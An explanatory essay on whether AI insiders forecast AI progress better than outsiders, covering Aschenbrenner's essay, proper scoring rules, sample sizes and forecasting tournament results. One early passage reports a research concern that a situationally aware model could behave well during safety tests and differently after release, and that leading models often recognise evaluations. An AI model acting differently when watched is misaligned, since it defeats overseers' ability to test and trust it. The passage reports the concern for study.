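# Claims of special insight into AI progress, and how they are checked

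## What "situational awareness" means and what its users claim

Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators gave the term a technical meaning, and AI safety researchers later applied it to language models. Since 2024, people have also used it in arguments about how fast artificial intelligence will advance. They claim that a small group, most of them working at or near the leading AI companies, sees where the technology is heading before others do.

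Few people can look inside those companies, but many, including governments, investors and anyone choosing a career, have to act on somebody's forecast. If the group does have special insight, its members make privileged forecasts, meaning forecasts that are more accurate than an outsider's because of what the forecasters know, how they reason, or both. Otherwise, an outsider can learn little from their confidence.

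### Pilots and language models

Most researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, start from a model of situational awareness that Mica Endsley published in 1995. The model has three levels, which *Situational Awareness*, a page by the engineers' professional body IEEE, illustrates with everyday examples. The first level is perception, as when a pilot reads the altitude and heading or an operator watches the process temperatures on a control panel. The second is comprehension, in which the operator combines separate readings to understand what is happening. The third is projection, which means predicting how things will develop in the near future if nobody acts. Each level depends on the ones below it.

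Researchers in this field have long had to distinguish people who have situational awareness from people who only feel that they do. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, and finds the most extensive evidence for a method that tests people directly. The experimenter freezes a simulated task at an unpredictable moment, asks the participant what is happening and what will happen next, and marks the answers against those of experts who know the full situation. Asking participants to rate their own awareness afterwards is easier, but most studies that compared the leading self-rating scale with direct tests found no significant correlation. One explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. Participants who have just performed well may also rate their awareness highly even when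 the test shows that it was poor. In one study, participants tended to rate their awareness higher when they were more confident and when their answers were less accurate.

*Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying*, a review of teamwork under stress, describes a similar gap among soldiers. Those who misread a situation but felt in control of it could become overconfident and take more risks.

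These findings concern nurses, pilots and soldiers, mostly over the length of an exercise, so they apply only loosely to forecasts about a technology over years. Forecasts about AI in 2030 also can't yet be checked against a known answer, as judgments in a simulator can. Even so, the findings give a reason to treat forecasters' confidence in their own understanding as weak evidence that they are right, and to look for a way to test their forecasts.

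AI safety researchers use the term more narrowly. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like itself, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. If the story mentions a medicine that Brad Pitt must take every day, he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he may be the man in the story. Researchers worry that a model with this knowledge could behave well during a safety test and differently after release.

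Berglund and colleagues judged that the base models of the time had at best a weak form of situational awareness. In 2026 Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues reported in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often recognise an evaluation as one. None of this implies that the models are conscious. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as testable through behaviour, and warns against confusing it with awareness in philosophy or psychology. The concept still resembles Endsley's model. *AI Awareness*, a 2025 survey, describes the tests on language models as measuring the observable outcomes of the loop from perception to projection.

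The dispute over who can foresee AI progress took its name, "situational awareness", from an essay. It concerns people's foresight, not the information models have about themselves.

### What Aschenbrenner's essay claims

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. By his own account, he was fired for seeking outside feedback on a safety document, which OpenAI saw as leaking sensitive information, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Two months later he published a 165-page series of essays and launched an investment fund. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, noted that the essays relied on a good deal of speculation and projection, but called them a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley.

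In the introduction to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) writes that talk in San Francisco had moved within a year from $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion clusters, and then to trillion-dollar ones. He says outsiders had missed this change. Financial analysts who followed the chipmaker Nvidia thought 2024 might be close to the peak, and commentators still dismissed language models as devices for predicting the next word. Aschenbrenner estimates that "perhaps a few hundred" people have situational awareness, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, and counts himself among them.

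His main reason for trusting these people is their record. Others had derided them as crazy a few years earlier, he writes, but they "trusted the trendlines" and so correctly predicted the recent advances. He adds that they are the smartest people he has ever met and are building the technology. The introduction names no member of the group except him and quotes no dated forecast by any of them, so a reader cannot check the record from the text.

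He is more careful about the future, saying it "remains to be seen" whether the group is also right about the next few years. He writes that its members may end up as an odd footnote in history or be remembered alongside Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, physicists who helped create the atomic bomb. A note at the foot of the introduction lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". So although he used to work at OpenAI, he does not ask readers to trust him because he knows secrets. He does go on to thank people from AI companies, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, so some of his knowledge of the field presumably came from conversations with insiders.

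In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner returns to the few hundred and asks readers to consider what follows if they are right. He says they all expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, to arrive this decade, but otherwise hold "a fairly wide spectrum" of opinion. He scorns two camps at the centre of the San Francisco scene, one that wants an indefinite pause and one that wants to press ahead and denies the risks, so it is unclear how many of the few hundred would agree with his own forecast. He also writes that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong, and that the error bars are very large.

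Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, he writes that ideas that used to be abstract now feel "extremely visceral", and that he can basically name the cluster on which a developer will train AGI and the people who will matter. This is a self-rating by the standards of the pilot studies.

Aschenbrenner sets out the trendlines in the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models had roughly tripled each year, growing by about half an order of magnitude, and better algorithms had reduced the computing needed for a given result at about the same pace. He takes these figures largely from public estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Over the four years after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, each trend alone would give a factor of 100, and together they would give a factor of 10,000.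 He adds gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools, though he admits these are hard to quantify. He concludes that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He argues that nobody needs special access to see this, and that "situational awareness on AI isn't actually that hard" for anyone who steps back and looks at the trends.

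That remark is hard to reconcile with his claim about the few hundred, and it describes only part of his method, which combines straight lines on a graph with hearsay and a fair amount of personal judgement. His best guess for the four years was a factor of about 100,000, ten times what the two trends imply. The difference allows for computing clusters larger than the long-run trend would give, and his support for it includes a rumour about a Microsoft and OpenAI cluster. On whether developers will run out of text to train on, he notes that industry insiders "seem to be very bullish" and that the companies keep the relevant results to themselves. To get from more computing to a machine that can replace a researcher, he compares GPT-2 with a preschooler and GPT-4 with a smart high-school student, a comparison he calls highly imperfect.

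### The complaint about tone

Critics soon objected that this story resembles a conspiracy theory. In it, the world is asleep and will "wake up", and fate has placed the author among the few people who already know. The critics argued that such stories let believers dismiss anyone who disagrees as lacking awareness. They also objected to the comparison with the atomic bomb, because the Manhattan Project was a single organised programme with one goal, whereas AI work is spread across thousands of people in universities and competing companies around the world, and much of it is commercial. Other critics were more concerned that if officials come to believe an all-out race with China is unavoidable, their belief can help start one. Such a forecast is also hard to grade, since it may help bring about what it predicts.

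Defenders of the essay answered that its prophetic tone does not determine whether it is right about trends in computing, and they wanted critics to address its individual arguments. Aschenbrenner also gives dates and quantities for much of what he expects, which conspiracy theorists seldom do. This has allowed others to check his predictions against events.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it does not answer the part of the complaint that concerns logic. The closing chapter describes the few hundred as the people "who understand just how crazy things are about to get", which makes membership depend on holding that belief. Anyone who studies the same evidence and expects slower progress is excluded, however much they know, so the members' agreement cannot count as evidence that the belief is true.

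A fair test therefore has to select people by some other criterion, such as employment, professional knowledge or forecasting record. Insiders work at a leading AI company, or recently did, and may know unpublished facts. Domain experts are a wider group with professional knowledge of AI, inside or outside those companies, and include university researchers in machine learning. Superforecasters need not know anything about AI. Forecasting tournament organisers selected them for high accuracy in earlier rounds, usually on questions about politics and economics.

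### Separating the claim into parts

Even if the people are chosen fairly, the claim that "they see further" could mean that they know unpublished facts, interpret public facts better, or have better judgement in general. Any of these could be true without the others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The group's foresight may come from unpublished facts, since an employee may know how a training run went months before the public does. If so, insiders should beat well-informed outsiders on questions that such facts can settle, such as how the next model will score on a given test. Their lead should shrink on questions about the distant future and fade after they leave the company. It should also have grown over time. Aschenbrenner observes that until recently companies published their best techniques and everyone was doing much the same thing, but that by 2024 the key ideas were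 becoming trade secrets. His own essay is poor evidence either way, since he says it uses no information more secret than gossip.

He does offer an example of reading public facts better. MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, made up of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When it was released in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and the researchers who built it wrote that simply making models larger would be an impractical way to get strong results. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well models would do by June 2022. The best model that June scored about 50%, well above the top of the forecasters' range. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey had been even more pessimistic than the forecasters.

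This is good evidence that forecasters and researchers, including the benchmark's own makers, expected too little progress. Checking whether the few hundred expected the right amount would require their own forecasts for the same benchmark, written down in August 2021. Aschenbrenner also picked the example knowing how it had turned out. Stronger evidence would compare answers from different groups with the same published data to a list of questions fixed in advance, including some on which progress later disappointed.

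The comparison should also include a baseline, a simple rule such as "the trend continues" that a forecaster must beat to show skill. If the rule does as well as the few hundred people, their forecasts may still have been right, but anyone could have matched them by extending the trend. An outsider would then do better to adopt the rule than to defer to the group.

Citing how smart the group is amounts to claiming that its members have better judgement in general. If so, they should forecast well on many questions over several years, including questions where they have no inside knowledge and no obvious trend to extend. Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they know much less about AI than insiders do. If they match insiders on AI questions, closeness to the technology adds little to accuracy. If they do worse, general forecasting skill doesn't make up for knowing less about the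 subject.

How much an outsider should defer depends on which part of the claim is true. Outsiders cannot copy an advantage in information, but it lasts only until the information is published. Anyone can learn a better way of reading public data. Good judgement belongs to individuals, and finding them requires scoring each person's predictions.

All of these tests need something measurable to forecast. Benchmark scores are the easiest to use, but models can quickly get close to the maximum score. On MATH, they had passed 90% by the time Aschenbrenner wrote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

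The meaning of AGI is much less settled, because forecasters define it differently and sometimes change the definition as they go. Aschenbrenner's first chapter alone uses several definitions. In one place AGI means models as smart as experts that can work alongside people as colleagues. In another it means models that can automate basically all jobs that people could do remotely. Where he defines the term outright, he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. A system might meet this last standard and still be unable to do legal work, for example, so two people who both forecast AGI by 2027 may be predicting different things.

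## How a forecast is scored

A forecast is evidence of insight only if events could have shown it to be wrong. Much of what people say about AI is too vague for that. Suppose that in January 2024 someone predicted that AI would soon be as good at maths as the best students. A supporter could have declared this true within months, when a chatbot passed some hard exam, while a sceptic could still deny it today by finding a school problem that a model gets wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) use the term "proto-question" for a question at this stage, when its general meaning is clear but nobody could settle it objectively.

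### From a claim to a score

To make the claim testable, the forecaster has to specify an event, a deadline and a source for the result before anyone knows the outcome. A better version would be that by 31 December 2025 an AI system will reach the gold-medal threshold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, within the contestants' time limit and without human help, as judged by markers the organisers approve. Without the time limit, a system that searched for a week might count. Without the deadline, the claim could never be proved false, and without named markers, the two sides may argue over whether a company can mark its own model's proofs.

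The forecaster then publishes a dated probability, say 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the question resolves as yes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

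A forecast's score depends heavily on its probability, and "will soon" could mean 55% or 99%. Those two forecasts score 0.2025 and 0.0001 if the event happens, and 0.3025 and 0.9801 if it does not. Someone who never gives a number can claim to have been nearly certain if the event happens, or to have been only guessing if it does not.

Even a precise score means little without other forecasters' scores to compare it with. The forecaster who said 70% scored 0.09, which would be the worst score if everyone else had said 95%, but far better than the others' 0.81 if they had said 10%. Forecasting platforms therefore report relative scores. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that the platform compares each user's score with the crowd's median. On Metaculus, a forecaster's "Peer score" is the average difference between their score and everyone else's on the same question,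 so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero, according to its *Scores FAQ*. These comparisons are fair only between forecasts made at about the same time, because someone answering in June 2025 has seen a year and a half of results that weren't available in January 2024.

Metaculus also compares forecasters with a baseline that gives every outcome the same chance, which is easy to beat. For AI, a judge should add two more baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Individual forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament failed to beat them.

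### Why honesty gets the best score

A scoring rule should give forecasters no reason to exaggerate. The most obvious rule, a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. A forecaster who gives the true probability of rolling a six, one in six, scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

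Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define a rule as proper if forecasters expect their lowest penalty when they state what they believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. The Brier score, which dates from work on weather forecasts in 1950, is strictly proper. Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the average is:

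p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is zero only when q equals p. For events that happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% gets an average score of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. One who says 95% adds 0.15², or 0.0225, for an average of 0.1825.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score further below 0. In the same example, the two forecasters average −0.50 and −0.64. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that, when the events are independent, the forecaster with the best total gave the highest probability to the whole sequence of outcomes.

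The two rules differ most in how they score near-certain forecasts. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the logarithmic score by only about 0.009 if the event happens, but lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, which is why Metaculus accepts nothing above 99.9%. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is 1, and a long run of good forecasts can make up for it. Anyone who calls an AI milestone "certain" therefore risks much more under the logarithmic rule.

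### How many questions it takes

A gap of 0.0225 is easy to miss because luck moves the scores by much more. When an event happens, the forecaster who says 95% beats the one who says 80% by 0.0375 (0.0025 against 0.04). When it doesn't, the first forecaster loses by 0.2625 (0.9025 against 0.64). So the overconfident forecaster does better on four questions out of five, but loses more on the fifth than they gained on the other four.

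The difference has two possible values, 0.30 apart, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so its standard deviation is 0.30 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.12. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.12/√n. The expected gap of 0.0225 reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when 0.0225 = 2 × 0.12/√n, which gives an n of about 114.

With 114 questions, the chance of a clear result is only 50%, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 230 questions. With 20 questions, the overconfident forecaster scores better about one time in five. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. By the same calculation, it takes about 1,000 questions to tell a forecaster who says 85% from one who says 80%. The logarithmic score requires somewhat fewer questions, about 80 instead of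 the original 114.

*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, an article for Metaculus's journal, reached a similar conclusion by simulating a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, and others whose forecasts contained random noise. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Few people have made 100 dated, checkable forecasts about AI, so a few famous correct forecasts cannot establish that somebody has special insight.

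### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters can do well at calibration, discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between calibration and usefulness with an imaginary papal election among 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred becomes Pope. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites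 wins instead of one in ten, but it is far more useful. The Brier score reflects both qualities and is lower, and therefore better, for the second forecaster (0.0085 against 0.0099).

The same could be true of AI insiders. If they reliably predicted which milestones would come first but overstated every probability, outsiders could use their ranking and lower the probabilities. A well-calibrated group that could not tell which milestones were more likely to be met on time would be of little use to anyone who already knew how often such milestones arrive on time.

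Average Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) notes that saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and warns against direct comparisons between different sets of questions. A forecaster who says 5% for events that happen 5% of the time averages 0.0475 without any ability to tell which ones will happen. An insider who scores 0.10 on one list has therefore not necessarily outperformed a superforecaster who scores 0.15 on another.

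When two people have answered different questions, a judge can compare each person's score with the score that their own probabilities imply, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* describes. A forecaster who always says 95% should expect a score of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The overconfident forecaster in the earlier example averaged 0.1825, nearly four times as much. A judge can use this comparison to detect overconfidence on any set of questions, but not to tell who knows more.

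### Forecasts of a number or a date

Many AI forecasts give a number, such as a benchmark score or a time horizon, instead of a yes or no. The forecaster usually states a median and an interval. The outcome should be equally likely to fall above or below the median, and an 80% interval should contain the outcome four times out of five.

A judge can score the median by its distance from the outcome. On average, forecasters minimise this distance by stating their true median. To score an 80% interval, the judge adds its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The factor of ten gives forecasters a reason to state their true interval. Widening one end by a point adds one point to the score, but removes ten when the outcome lies beyond that end, which should happen one time in ten. Suppose one forecaster gives a range of 45 to 75 for a benchmark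 score and another gives 35 to 88. If the result is 85, the first scores 30 + 100, or 130, and the second scores 53. If the result is 60, the first scores 30 and the second still scores 53.

For quantities that grow by doubling, a judge should measure errors as ratios. If a model's time horizon turns out to be eight hours, forecasts of four and sixteen hours are both wrong by one doubling, although the second misses by twice as many hours. When forecasters give a probability distribution, Metaculus scores them using the logarithm of the probability density they assigned to the actual value.

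Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are harder to score. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that no such forecast has resolved, and that a person who is well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. AGI could arrive long after 2030 without proving a median forecast of 2030 wrong, since that forecast allows a 50% chance of a later date. Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to check by giving a probability for each year, under one fixed definition of AGI, so that one question resolves every year.

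### Why AI questions rise and fall together

The figure of 114 assumes independent questions, but questions about AI benchmarks are far from independent, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between the 12 benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models.

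The pattern has exceptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out as strong at coding and weak at vision and maths. But Zhu also found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Anyone who misjudges the general pace of progress is therefore likely to be wrong in the same direction on most benchmarks.

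If the results of any two questions have a correlation of ρ, n questions carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between forecasters' results, which may well be lower than the correlation between models' scores. If it is 0.4, about half of Zhu's figure, twenty questions are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones. At 0.3, they are equivalent to three. Adding similar questions hardly helps, because at 0.4 the total can never exceed the equivalent of 2.5 independent questions.

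Correlation between outcomes also favours bold forecasters over careful ones. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether every coin in a later series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. One forecaster always says 67%, another always says 33%, and a third admits to not knowing how the hidden toss came out and says 50%. In a long series, one of the first two almost certainly wins, and the one who said 50% comes second.

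Many forecasts about AI depend on the same unknown, the pace of progress. Somebody who assumed fast progress in 2021 could have beaten more cautious forecasters on many benchmarks, and all those wins might reflect a single correct guess. This weakens Aschenbrenner's appeal to the record of the few hundred people he credits with insight into AI. A better test would collect new forecasts at several dates and cover matters that benchmarks do not settle, such as prices, regulation and how many firms use the technology. Metaculus can give closely related questions less weight in its tournaments, which limits the problem within a single tournament.

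### Questions that mislead

Even experienced writers produce some questions that have to be annulled. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. Their automated system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after strict filtering and the removal of duplicates. They estimate that about 4% of those still had no valid answer. In a sample of 100, a human checker had to annul one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

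The system also recorded the wrong result for about 5% of questions. Such errors add noise and also change which forecast scores best. In a simple model by Paleka and colleagues, where true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a 5% error rate means that a forecaster gets the best logarithmic score by never going above 91% or below 9%. A forecaster who was rightly sure of an event would therefore lose points by reporting that confidence.

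Benchmarks also complicate scoring because they do not stay fixed. Like MATH, the expert-knowledge test MMLU soon became too easy. Leading models' scores rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, and later models clustered in the high 80s, where it is hard to tell a forecaster's good judgement from luck. Benchmark developers sometimes replace a test with a harder one of nearly the same name, as with the reasoning tests ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2. Sarma and colleagues also report that outside evaluators often obtain much lower scores than model developers announce. In 2025 the version of a model that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. A sound forecasting question therefore specifies the benchmark's version, who must run it, and whether the model must be publicly available.

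Choosing questions after the fact can bias a comparison even when every answer is correct. News reports favour things that happened, so questions drawn from them do too. Paleka and colleagues found a question in one set about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. AI forecasts have a less obvious version of this problem. A question such as "Will AI do this by 2030?" can resolve early only as yes, because a no has to wait for the deadline. Grading only the questions that have resolved by 2026 therefore favours forecasters who expected fast progress. Graders can avoid this by including only questions that could have resolved either way by the grading date.

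Some questions depend on what people will later say about events, rather than directly on the events. One in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Another, from the institute's regular survey of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*.

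The answer to the panel question is an estimate of the panel's vote, though it is easy to mistake for a probability of rapid progress. Suppose a member thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, that 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 15% would choose it if it did not. The member's best estimate of the vote for "rapid" is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15%, or 29%. A member who thought rapid progress much more likely, but trusted the panel less, could give the same answer.

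*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues for scoring people partly on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, because the outcomes that matter most may take decades to arrive. But if the members of a panel share an outlook, a forecaster can score well by predicting that outlook, whether or not it is correct. Asking forecasters separately how likely rapid progress is and how they expect the panel to vote would let readers distinguish what they believe about AI from what they believe about the panel.

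## Tournaments and experiments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The AI questions are one of the few direct tests of whether AI professionals forecast AI better than people who are simply good at forecasting.

### Experts against superforecasters

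The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The tournament began in June, and participants made their last updates on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had an incentive both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made others more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. In its summary of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute highlights four questions about AI. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (a collection of exams), and QuALITY (a test of how well a model understands long passages). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

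| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. On average, the experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% probability and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The experts did better, but their forecasts were still poor. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% had a score of 0.95. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

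The lead also disappeared when the institute looked at all the subjects together. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, a difference that luck could easily produce. The climate questions help explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

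In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Experts may tend to be optimistic about their own subject. If so, they did better on AI partly because AI happened to advance quickly. Two fields are too few to settle this, but the climate result is enough to show that the AI result doesn't prove specialists forecast better in general.

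Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The institute says both groups failed to beat the two simple baselines partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" would have failed on all four AI questions in the table, so that rule's overall win is little help in deciding whom to trust on AI.

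In 2022, pooling everyone's forecasts improved accuracy far more than finding the right expert would have. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There is weak evidence that the pooled median did slightly better than a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat extrapolating the trend.

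### What the four AI questions are worth

The ratio in the table's last column is one measure of how strongly the four AI questions favour the experts. It divides the experts' probability for an outcome by the superforecasters'. A ratio of 2.3 on MATH means that the experts considered the result 2.3 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply:

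2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

Multiplying the experts' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four events would happen. Multiplying the superforecasters' gives about 1 in 32,000. Someone who initially favored neither group's view of AI, and who accepted this calculation, would end up about 98% confident that the experts' view was better.

But the outcomes weren't independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, and two of them were about mathematics. At the other extreme, the four questions could count as four readings of a single fact, that progress was fast. A reasonable figure for that single observation is the geometric mean of the ratios, the fourth root of 65:

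65^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

At 2.8 to 1, the same person would end up only 74% confident in the experts' view. The right ratio is somewhere between 2.8 to 1 and 65 to 1. If the results had a correlation of 0.4, four questions would carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, which gives a ratio of roughly 7 to 1 (2.8 raised to the power 1.8). This estimate is rough, but it is probably closer to the right ratio than 65 to 1.

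Even the 7 to 1 figure should be lowered, because these four indicators stand out for being surprises, and the 38 resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress. Surprisingly fast progress favours whichever group expected faster progress, whatever its reasons.

The experts who finished the tournament may have done better on AI because they understood the technology, or because they belonged to circles where people already expected it to advance quickly, and the tournament can't separate these explanations. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one commenter quoted the tournament report on how the experts were recruited. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about advanced AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of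 the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The institute cautioned that its experts were not representative of their fields.

Some of the AI questions also had few AI specialists answering them, so *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* combined several kinds of expert to compare the tournament's forecasts with a model by Epoch AI. Epoch assumed that spending on training would grow by between 34% and 91% a year. Both groups' forecasts implied much slower growth, 6% to 11% for the superforecasters and 6% to 20% for the experts. On this question, at least, the experts were only slightly closer than the superforecasters to the trend that Aschenbrenner later asked his readers to follow.

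### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views of the distant future to trust. In the original forecasts, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

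The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant.

This finding is weaker than it appears because 38 questions, many of them related, measure an individual's skill poorly, and a noisy measure of skill will correlate weakly with anything. A more serious problem is that, according to the tournament report, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Where the two groups expected the same things by 2025, the outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and it will help distinguish the groups only where they gave different answers.

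Few participants changed their minds during discussion, although the tournament paid them to persuade one another. Participants blamed the slow exchange of written comments, the effort it took to read other people's notes and the large anonymous teams. But Sarma and colleagues report that, outside the tournament too, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. If so, the disagreement can't come entirely from some people knowing facts that others lack.

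When the institute asked members of the public to give the probability of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had yet tested it on them. A difference between 6% and 1% may partly reflect how people handle small probabilities.

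### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

An earlier contest shows how much a judgment of forecasters can depend on the date. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had built the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, and the forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by giving accurate probabilities. Aschenbrenner's example of forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH comes from this contest.

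*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The forecasters had expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tail of their forecasts. Progress on a video benchmark was also somewhat faster than forecast, but progress on recognising deliberately distorted images was somewhat slower, so assuming faster progress on every benchmark would have been a mistake.

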